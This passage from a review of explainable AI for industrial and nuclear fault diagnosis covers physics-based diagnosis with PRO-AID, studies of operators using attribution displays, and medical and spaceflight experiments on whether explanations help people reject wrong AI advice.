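Argonne's PRO-AID also separates the diagnosis from the wording, but its diagnosis comes from the physics of the plant. Dave and colleagues tested it on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. A heat exchanger in the loop uses the hot sodium on its way to be cleaned to warm the clean sodium coming back. The heat that one side loses should equal the heat that the other side gains, so a simplified check is

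mismatch = hot flow × (hot inlet temperature − hot outlet temperature) − cold flow × (cold outlet temperature − cold inlet temperature)

Suppose both flows are 1 unit, the hot side cools from 300 to 200°C, and the cold side warms from 150 to 250°C. Both changes are 100 degrees, so the mismatch is 0. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot side seems to cool by 90 degrees, and the mismatch becomes −10.

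One mismatch cannot show which of the sensors is wrong. PRO-AID therefore calculates several versions of the check, some of which replace a real thermometer with a temperature worked out from other readings. In the test, staff at the facility added 10 degrees to the reading of the hot-outlet thermometer, TC 117. About a minute later, five mismatches had become too large to be noise. All five checks used TC 117, while each of the other three thermometers was missing from at least one. All five also used a flow meter, but a fault in it would have produced a different pattern, so only a fault in TC 117 matched the results.

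The language model GPT-4 received this result with the list of checks and the sensors each one used. Its output correctly identified the thermometer fault and included the reason that the other faults would have caused different mismatches. Because the mismatch describes the plant, an operator can repeat this reasoning from the readings, and an engineer could confirm the mismatch with a calculator. This is impossible with a SHAP score, which describes the classifier and takes the classifier and many more calculations to check.

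The language model's comments on individual sensors were less convincing. It described a healthy thermometer, TC 119, as becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that it was working normally. The conclusion was right but did not follow from the reason given. Dave and colleagues try to prevent such errors by controlling the information the model receives, but they do not describe checking the finished text. Klymenko's rules would catch an invented number or a wrong cause, but not a conclusion that does not follow from its reason. The demonstration covers one deliberately introduced fault, so it gives no error rate for the diagnoses or the explanations.

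| | Text from SHAP scores | PRO-AID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the diagnosis | A trained neural network | Mismatches between readings and physical laws |
| Content of the explanation | Each input's share in the network's output | The failed checks and the faults that fit them |
| How an operator can check it | By changing inputs and rerunning the network | By comparing the readings |
| Main source of error in the content | Misleading scores or an unreliable network | An inaccurate or incomplete plant model |

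Physics-based diagnosis needs a model of every component it covers. Argonne National Laboratory describes software, PRO-AID, that builds this model from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, using a library of parts such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers. The user does not need to supply a list of possible faults, which avoids one weakness of classifiers that must choose from a fixed list. However, the software can locate a fault only if there are enough sensors around it. When two faults would affect the same checks, PRO-AID ranks them by probability, and the operator has to look for another symptom.

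An engineer could use both approaches together. If a neural network diagnosed a tube leak, comparing the water entering and leaving the primary circuit could confirm that water was being lost, though it might not show where. PRO-AID has run on equipment data from two US nuclear utilities, and nuclear operators have used it in studies on a full plant simulator.

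## What happens when plant operators are shown explanations?

Few researchers have shown attribution scores to people who work in plants. Those studies mostly asked whether people liked, understood or trusted the display, not whether it improved their decisions.

### Predicting a hidden forecast

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested a display with 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. The mining operators ran flotation, in which air bubbles carry copper minerals out of a slurry of ground ore. The pulp operators ran a process that removes lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres. Both processes respond slowly, so operators have to judge where the process is heading well before the result appears.

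The display showed a forecast of a key quantity instead of a fault diagnosis. This was the copper concentration for the mine and the kappa number, which indicates how much lignin is left, for the pulp mill. The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that learns weights for its inputs as part of the calculation. The display used these weights as importance scores, which, unlike SHAP scores, came from inside the model. It also showed how precise past forecasts had been, each sensor's readings, and the model's attention weight for each moment.

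The main test of understanding was whether operators could predict the model's forecast. A researcher covered a new forecast with paper but left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where the hidden line would go and said how many units the value would rise or fall.

Only four operators used the importance or attention scores to do this, two of seven from the pulp mill and two of six from the mine. The others looked at the sensors they check every day. The group sizes add up to 13 instead of 14, and they don't match a split of six pulp mill operators and eight miners. The pulp mill and mine labels may have been swapped, but either way fewer than a third of the operators used the explanations.

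The four who did had also shown a better grasp of the display earlier in the session. Brorsson and colleagues suggest that the others may have fallen back on familiar methods because they did not understand the scores. The task also resembled their ordinary work, since operators every day predict where a process is heading without a model.

An operator who knows the process well can therefore pass this test without understanding the model. If the kappa number is about to rise by two units and the model forecasts this correctly, an operator who ignores the explanations but reads the process well will give the same answer as one who understands the model. Their answers differ only when the model is wrong. If it forecasts a fall instead, the operator who understands the model should predict a fall on the hidden graph, even while expecting the kappa number to rise.

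Brorsson and colleagues did not balance right and wrong forecasts, and recommend that future studies do so. They also don't report how close the operators' predictions came to the hidden forecasts. The result shows which information operators looked at, but not whether the explanations helped those who used them.

All eight miners had trouble finding the information they wanted during this task. The researchers asked further questions and learned that the display left out sensors the miners normally use. If the model did not use those sensors, omitting them from the importance scores was faithful to the model. But the miners still needed those readings to judge whether the forecast made sense.

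### Importance mistaken for cause

In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) analysed the interviews from the same sessions and concluded that feature importance alone was not enough. Most operators did not understand the table of importance scores at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often thought that a sensor with a high score would cause the forecast quantity to change. Some pulp operators were puzzled that the kappa number was important for forecasting the kappa number.

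This makes sense for a forecasting model, because a recent value often helps predict the next one. But operators usually explain a process by cause and effect, and the kappa number does not cause itself. Operators could misread SHAP scores for a plant fault in the same way, even if the display avoided the words "root cause".

Most operators also believed the model could adjust the important variables by itself to improve its results. A few thought it could act directly on the process, for example by changing the dose of a chemical. They were used to automatic controllers that do this. Zhang and colleagues warn that this belief could make operators passive, since there is little reason to step in if the model is already correcting the problem.

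Some operators also misunderstood the display of past precision, taking its bands for the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers explained the bands, operators generally did not use them to judge how far to trust a forecast. Adding a confidence figure to a diagnosis may therefore help little unless operators learn how to use it.

The one clear effect of the importance scores on behaviour was that operators looked at the highest-scored sensors first. This could save time when a screen cannot show every sensor at once, but it could also draw attention away from a reading that would expose a mistake, such as a normal radiation level when the classifier has wrongly diagnosed a tube leak based on charging flow.

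Some operators understood the scores but disagreed with the weight the model gave to different variables. Zhang and colleagues argue that explanations can build trust when they feature the variables operators consider essential, even if the model does not rely on them. Including such variables would make an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model, and the added trust would be unfounded. Designers could avoid this by showing the operators' preferred sensors in a separate panel, labelled as plant readings rather than as part of the explanation.

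Both studies were part of EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners that ended in April 2025. The project's guidebook of lessons, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends evaluating a model's performance separately from the quality of its explanations, and warns that operators often do not separate the two. After a bad forecast, they might dismiss an explanation that correctly showed why the forecast was bad.

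The guidebook also covers feedback from operators to the model. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted an easy way to give feedback and to learn what effect it had. But retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so an operator who reports a mistake may see it again later in the shift. An acknowledgement with the date of the next retraining would at least keep the operator from thinking the report had gone unread.

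### Fouled pumps at a nuclear plant

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have tested explanations with people from the US nuclear industry, for maintenance decisions rather than control-room diagnosis. Their example is the system that pumps river water through a plant's condenser to cool the steam leaving the turbine. Grass, debris and marine life can clog it, a problem called waterbox fouling. Maintenance analysts decide whether to have the system cleaned or let it run.

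The laboratory's software, VIPER, uses temperatures, motor current and other readings to diagnose the pumps. *Ensuring Interpretability of ML Technologies for Predictive Maintenance on Operating Nuclear Plants* (Walker, Lybeck and colleagues, 2022) describes an early display that showed the diagnosis alongside each reading's importance, forecast and historical range. In a preliminary evaluation, participants treated the model as one more source of evidence. They were more likely to trust it after checking other information on the screen.

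Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, call this "trust but verify" and trace it to the safety culture of nuclear plants, where staff do not base decisions on a single source. They added a choice between two post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, then showed a reduced version of the display at a nuclear instrumentation conference and collected 32 survey responses.

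| Statement, in short | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The display gives enough information to trust the recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| The importance chart makes me comfortable with the recommendation | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I would make decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| I would trust the model over my own conclusion if they differed | 9 | 16 | 7 |

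Of the 27 people who said the display gave enough information to trust the recommendation, at least 16 did not say they would be comfortable deciding without fully understanding the algorithm. Two thirds of all respondents were neutral or uncomfortable about doing so. Walker and colleagues infer from a correlation of 0.60 between the answers to the two questions that people with sufficient information would probably be comfortable making such decisions. But the correlation only means that people who gave a higher rating on one question tended to give a higher rating on the other.

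The last statement in the table comes closest to the operator's problem, but neither answer to it is right in general, because one leads to overreliance and the other to underreliance. One respondent gave a more useful answer: investigate the first disagreement closely, and rely on the model more if it turns out to be right. The disagreement in the survey was imaginary, so the results could not show whether people would do this. The respondents were also probably not the maintenance analysts the laboratory designed the software for.

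### Seven people check a diagnosis

The next studies involved people closer to the intended users. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated VIPER at an event for a nuclear utility's employees. Each demonstration lasted two to five minutes, and 14 to 24 people answered each survey question. At least three control-room operators also reviewed the software.

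The response was mostly positive. Of the 22 people who commented on whether any information was unnecessary, 17 said none was. Several wanted more information, such as the normal range of each reading or the time left before a failure. Three remarks suggested a fear that AI would replace the staff. The answers are useful for design, but they came from visitors who had only watched someone else use the software.

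For a longer study, the researchers recruited seven people with some experience of nuclear maintenance or its software. The sessions were remote, and a researcher operated the display on each participant's spoken instructions. Participants first spent ten minutes describing what they saw, with no introduction to the display. The researchers then explained it, went through a case of waterbox fouling and asked about the design.

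Most participants said they relied on the feature-importance table to verify the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues conclude that people were using the table as intended, but the table cannot verify a diagnosis. It shows which readings were important to the model's answer, and the model produces such a table even when its answer is wrong.

A test case in the same report illustrates the problem. VIPER runs three models and takes a majority vote. The neural network correctly diagnosed fouling with high confidence, but the other two models missed it and outvoted the network. The most important reading for all three was the differential temperature, which is how much the water warms as it passes through the condenser. Anyone who checked only the top of each table would therefore have seen the same reading listed for the correct diagnosis and the wrong ones.

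The sign of a score can matter more than its rank. In another test case, the fault was in a pump's diffuser, a part that slows the water as it leaves the pump. The neural network diagnosed this correctly, but a second model wrongly diagnosed fouling. Differential temperature again ranked first for both, but for the neural network it counted against a diffuser fault and was outweighed by the other readings. An analyst who noticed the negative sign would know that the evidence was mixed.

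A chart elsewhere on the screen is a better check because it shows a reading alongside its past values without using the diagnosis. Several participants found this history very helpful, and some wanted more of it. Three asked for other context, such as how long the equipment had been running or what healthy and fouled systems look like. With examples of both, an analyst could compare current readings directly with each condition.

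The study measured understanding only in simple ways. When asked for the current diagnosis, the most basic result on the screen, six of the seven participants named it correctly. Two said that the overall diagnosis did not stand out from those of the three separate models, so a user might mistake one model's diagnosis for the overall one when the vote is split.

Participants rated the display's ease of use at 5.2 out of 7 on average. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated mental demand at 7 out of 20, which is fairly low, but they were not at the controls and had no plant to look after. On a questionnaire about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next, they rated the available information highly, at 16 out of 20. These self-ratings cannot detect someone who has confidently misunderstood the situation, but a researcher could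 do so by hiding the screen and asking participants what state the pump is in.

The study produced seven design recommendations, and the laboratory had carried out two of them by the time of the report. One was to show the link between each sensor's check box and its row in the importance table, because most participants had found the boxes confusing. The other was to make the zoom control easier to understand. The laboratory had not yet carried out the recommendation to make the overall diagnosis stand out.

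### Experiments still on paper

The laboratory's researchers have proposed several further experiments. In one, participants would make maintenance decisions with and without the model's recommendation on the screen. The recommendation would read "perform maintenance" or "delay maintenance" rather than give a condition and a confidence level, which could confuse people. Another experiment would compare trust among three groups: one shown the diagnosis alone, one shown the diagnosis with sensor readings, and one shown both with explanations.

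The second design could separate the effect of the explanations from that of the readings, which the earlier studies could not do, but it measures only trust. Adding a few wrong diagnoses and recording the participants' decisions would take little extra work and would show whether their trust was well placed.

A third design would have participants enter their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Visitors at the utility event suggested something similar, and the researchers expect trust to grow as the two answers match more often. However, a match does not prove that either answer is right, because a sensor that has drifted may lead both the participant and the model to the same wrong diagnosis. Participants would need to learn the pump's true condition after each case for their trust to follow the model's accuracy.

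Asking for the person's diagnosis first would also let researchers see whether the model's answer, or the explanation that came with it, made the person change a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In the studies so far, nobody recorded what participants would have decided alone.

The laboratory's later work is still preparatory. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), written with researchers at Old Dominion University, reviews earlier findings on what makes people trust AI, focusing on language models that answer questions about a plant. The review is meant to guide the design of later tools and evaluations.

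### Licensed crews and visible automation

In experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant, AI decision support improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but could lower their situation awareness. The experiments tested recommendations rather than attribution scores, so they don't show whether explanations would have kept operators better informed or only given them more to read.

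A related question is whether it helps operators to see what automatic systems are doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on this with crews of licensed nuclear operators in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the behaviour of a whole plant.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed what the automation for individual parts of the plant was doing. This included controllers, which keep a quantity such as pressure steady, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The crews appeared to perform better with this information. In the third, the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

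The first two results are encouraging for faults that a control loop hides. In a small steam generator tube leak, for example, a display showing that the charging system was working harder than usual would give the crew an early clue. The crew could check this information about the plant against the flow and level readings. But a SHAP score describes a calculation inside a classifier, and the experiments did not test whether crews benefit from seeing such scores.

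A diagnostic classifier is closer to the procedure automation in that it takes over part of the crew's thinking, but it leaves every action to the operator. The third result is therefore a reason to test explanations before relying on them, but it is not evidence that they would fail.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment that appears to be the third of these. It took place at HAMMLAB, a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators stepped in when it failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which may have made any effect of transparency harder to detect.

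There are two plausible reasons why the extra displays did not help. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that information about automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Or the crews may have had little need for the information. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 records for moments when operators lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these cases, the expected drop in performance did not appear.

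If operators were overloaded, a shorter display might have helped. If they had kept track of the plant anyway, no display would have made much difference in those scenarios, though one might in harder scenarios. A test of diagnostic explanations should therefore include cases that crews often get wrong without help.

Skraaning and colleagues also review experiments on a US military model of transparency, in which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Showing more information sometimes improved performance and trust, but the effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. The results are hard to combine because studies used the same label for different on-screen information. The reviewers conclude that this evidence is not good enough to guide design, and they advise nuclear designers to treat results from military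 tasks with caution.

Hiding how automation works can be worse than explaining it. Skraaning and colleagues discuss two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which a faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high and an automatic system repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual and training, and the pilots had no way to see that it was active or why. A message naming the sensor behind the system's actions could have helped them begin to diagnose the problem. Plant operators would need similar information if one faulty instrument could change a classifier's diagnosis.

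For complex AI, the reviewers suggest a compromise they call a translucent box, which would give operators a simplified reason for the system's output without fully explaining how it works. Most attribution displays already fit this description. However, the reviewers found no method for designing such systems, and they do not say how a regulator could check that a simplified reason was good enough.

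### Decisions nobody has counted

The studies of attribution displays in plants say much more about people's opinions than about their decisions.

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Trust | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brorsson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Interviews and a questionnaire | Hidden-forecast task and interviews, with many misreadings | Comments in interviews | Not reported |
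| Walker and colleagues' 2023 survey | Positive ratings | Not tested | Ratings of an imagined choice | Not tested |
| Walker and colleagues' 2024 walk-through | Mostly positive comments | Six of seven named the diagnosis | Most used the importance table as a check | Not tested |

None of these studies gave licensed crews SHAP scores, or any other explanation of a neural network's output, for both right and wrong diagnoses. The transparency experiments used licensed crews but tested a different kind of information. Cho and Lee's planned evaluation with operators could fill this gap if it includes wrong diagnoses.

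Such an experiment could use existing technology. Researchers could simulate tube leaks and charging-line leaks, with a faulty radiation monitor causing a classifier to misdiagnose some of them. Some crews would see the diagnosis and the ordinary plant readings, and others would see SHAP scores as well. The researchers would count separately how often each group accepted right diagnoses and rejected wrong ones. They would also record how long each decision took, since an explanation is of little use if it leads a crew to the right procedure too late.

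Finding enough crews is the hard part. Suppose ten crews see explanations and ten do not, and each crew receives two wrong diagnoses. If the crews without explanations reject 10 of their 20 wrong diagnoses and the crews with explanations reject 14, the improvement looks large. But if explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about one time in three. Researchers can recruit far more people for simpler tasks, and the most direct tests of wrong advice come from experiments in spaceflight and medicine.

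## Do explanations help people reject a wrong diagnosis?

Explanations protect against wrong diagnoses only if people who see them reject wrong diagnoses more often than people who don't. Most experiments report the share of all decisions that were correct, which can rise even while people accept more wrong diagnoses. The experiments in spaceflight and medicine, and a few with the general public, mostly tested heat maps, sentences or examples rather than SHAP scores.

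### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a classifier makes 100 diagnoses and 90 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 80 percent of the right diagnoses and 40 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90 and 70 percent. For simplicity, assume that rejecting a right diagnosis always leads to an error and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the correct answer.

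| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 84 |

These explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to 84, but they make operators worse at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Operators accept seven wrong diagnoses instead of four, and the difference between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong diagnoses falls from 40 percentage points to 20. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had succeeded.

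The explanations prevent nine rejections of right diagnoses but add three acceptances of wrong ones, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong diagnosis is over three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Suppose a crew loses 10 minutes when it rejects a right diagnosis and 60 minutes in the wrong procedure when it accepts a wrong one. The total loss is then 420 minutes without explanations and 510 minutes with them.

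The average also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it were right in only 70 cases out of 100, the same acceptance rates would give 74 correct decisions without explanations and 72 with them. At these rates, explanations raise the average only when the classifier is right more than 75 percent of the time. Experimenters choose how much wrong advice to include, so their choice can determine whether explanations seem to help.

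Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both the benefits and the harms of explanations. For each of 15 patients, 257 medical students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then revised their figures. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw written medical reasoning. The table shows the average percentage students gave to the correct medicine after seeing the advice.

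| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right (73% of cases) | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

The average gain was 3.3 points. By the same reasoning as before, the explanations would do net harm if a point lost under wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained under right advice. The students also became more certain after wrong advice if it came with an explanation.

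Opposite effects can even cancel out. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students advice on chest X-rays, with a written explanation, a heat map, both or neither. Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, clinicians who saw only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map.

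### Spacecraft anomalies

Diagnosing a spacecraft fault is the closest of these tasks to an operator's work, because both involve finding the cause of abnormal behaviour in a complex machine, often quickly. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI assistants had high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, recorded diagnosis times, and surveyed participants on trust, workload, situation awareness and confidence.

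People performed better in the sessions with explanations and reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. With about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust. Even so, the result is a reason not to use trust ratings to judge whether people can recognise an unreliable assistant.

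The study's abstract reports results by session and by the assistant's overall accuracy, but doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. The improvement could therefore have come from people accepting more diagnoses, both right and wrong, as in the worked example. Or the explanations could have helped people catch errors, which would be much more valuable in a control room.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which compared two levels of detail. In one session, an assistant called Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave numbers and detailed justifications. People performed worse in the half of the scenarios with high diagnostic uncertainty, but the detailed explanations were particularly effective there.

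This is encouraging for an operator who has to choose between a steam generator tube leak and a charging-line leak. But the detailed version differed in both its numbers and its justifications, so the benefit may have come from either or both. Both versions also contained some explanation, so the comparison does not show what people would have done with the diagnosis alone.

High uncertainty is also not the same as a wrong diagnosis, since Daphne may be uncertain and still rank the right fault first, or be confident and wrong. The abstract again gives no separate results for right and wrong advice. Explanations may work best when people can see that the assistant is uncertain, and that would not help when a classifier confidently names a familiar fault during an unfamiliar event.

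### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. It can be strong even without explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

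An experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses tested whether showing the evidence would prevent this. Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI-generated notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

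The researchers measured how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases. This separation increased by 53 to 67 percent with the best predictions and fell by 96 to 120 percent with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100 percent means that participants were no more concerned about emergencies than about other cases. If nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, for example, a fall of 120 percent would mean that they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

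Adding the notes to the prediction did not significantly change these results. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance fell sharply even when the accompanying data did not support the wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thinks overwhelmed any effect of the notes. All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong prediction.

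Heat maps did not help people reject wrong diagnoses in a study of 457 hospital clinicians either. According to Michigan Engineering, the clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and half of them saw maps of the chest X-ray regions the AI had used. With a normal model and its maps, accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The researchers also used models that they had deliberately trained to be biased, and *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

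DOTmed, a medical trade news site, reports that clinicians' accuracy did not recover when they saw the maps, even if the maps showed that a model had used irrelevant information. This negative result is important for plant explanations because engineers might hope that a similar warning, such as essential service water highlighted for a tube leak, will make an operator suspicious of the diagnosis.

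### Lay people, students and experienced doctors

Whether people check an explanation or learn from it may depend on their expertise. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

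In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), every participant saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The preprint reports the changes in lay people's accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
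| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as expected if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, heat maps reduced accuracy slightly more when the AI was wrong, and written explanations reduced it significantly more. Written explanations still gave the best average accuracy because the AI was wrong in only two of the 12 cases.

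The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves, from hundreds of possibilities. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first answer by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any of the four displays, and the researchers conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

However, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5 percent of cases before they saw the advice, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A physician who replaced one wrong answer with another from the AI would have shown overreliance without lowering the score. A better test would use cases that physicians usually diagnose correctly without help and count how often wrong advice changes their diagnosis.

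The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. The researchers call people deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would still have a 78 percent chance of missing both of two cases in which the AI was wrong. The measure works better for the lay people, who were right about 70 percent of the time without help.

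Other results suggest that expertise reduces reliance on AI but does not fully protect against its mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the physicians' task and found that the students relied more on the AI than the physicians did. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions reduced the most experienced radiologists' correct ratings from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent, a smaller fall than among beginners.

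In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu, who led the skin study, suggests a reason for the difference. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against it, whereas a lay person may use those reasons to form an opinion. If this is right, expertise helps only when the expert recognises the case. An experienced operator facing an unfamiliar combination of faults might have no diagnosis to compare with the classifier's.

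### Explanations that people can check

Heat maps gave a much better result in a 2026 mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer.

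The researchers counted how often radiologists followed altered advice given before their own reading, and how often they abandoned a correct first reading when the advice came afterwards. They treated both as bias and called the second anchoring bias.

| Bias | AI alone | AI with heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias, advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Anchoring bias, advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

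The heat maps appear to have halved both biases, but practice may explain part of the improvement. The same six people read the examinations three times, at least a month apart, and the session with heat maps seems to have come last. A study that varied the order of the sessions could separate the two effects.

The altered recommendations may also have been unusually easy to catch. The researchers changed the AI's answer, apparently without retraining the network. If the heat map still came from the original calculation, it could contradict the altered recommendation. When a network makes an error itself, the heat map reflects the calculation that produced the error, so it may fit the wrong answer well. The altered recommendations would be like a plant display that shows the wrong fault name beside the right evidence, which is not how a classifier usually fails.

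Kayser and colleagues tested explanations of real AI mistakes. Three experienced radiologists scored how much of each explanation was factually correct. Correct explanations helped clinicians when the AI was right but could mislead them when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong but the text explaining it was mostly correct, clinicians were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. Poor explanations of wrong advice were more useful, because their visible errors gave clinicians a reason to doubt the advice.

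The same could happen in a control room if a classifier misclassified a charging-line leak as a tube leak and the display showed high charging flow as the reason, since high flow is consistent with both leaks. An operator who checked the flow meter would see that the flow was high, and the wrong diagnosis would then seem better supported than it is.

In the X-ray study, combining text with a map helped when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Clinicians who saw both were then 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text, and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only a map. The map showed which part of the X-ray to look at, so clinicians could compare the text with the image. They still preferred text to maps by a wide margin and thought the model with maps was less accurate, although all the displays used the same model.

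A heat map helps only if the reader can interpret what it highlights. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heat map alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy. It mostly highlighted the tumour's border with the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked at features of the tumour itself. Accuracy improved by 2.8 percent when the display also showed how certain the algorithm was. Plant operators could have similar trouble with a display that highlights a sensor they rarely use.

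Examples may be easier to compare than heat maps. In an online experiment by Humer and colleagues, 501 people judged mushrooms with an AI's help. Showing similar examples improved decisions more than showing Grad-CAM heat maps did, although the effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

But examples can also persuade people to accept mistakes. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) studied how people classified images and text with AI advice. Inductive explanations, which argue from examples, were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong. In the skin study, the similar images all had the diagnosis the AI had chosen, so people could not use them to see how well another diagnosis would fit. A plant display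 could avoid this by showing the most similar stored tube leak beside the most similar charging-line leak.

Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, compared highlighted image regions (local explanations) with similar past cases (global explanations) among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. DOTmed reports that when the AI's advice was right, physicians were 92.8 percent accurate with local explanations and 85.3 percent accurate with global ones. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6 percent with local explanations and 26.1 percent with global ones. Similar cases may have helped physicians slightly in rejecting wrong advice, but they followed it far too often with either kind of explanation.

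For beginners, the benefit of correct explanations may not make up for the harm of misleading ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

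### Time to check

Reading an explanation takes time that a person could spend checking the diagnosis in other ways. In the X-ray study, clinicians took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a map. The time didn't depend significantly on whether the explanation was correct or matched the advice, so clinicians don't seem to have slowed down for misleading explanations.

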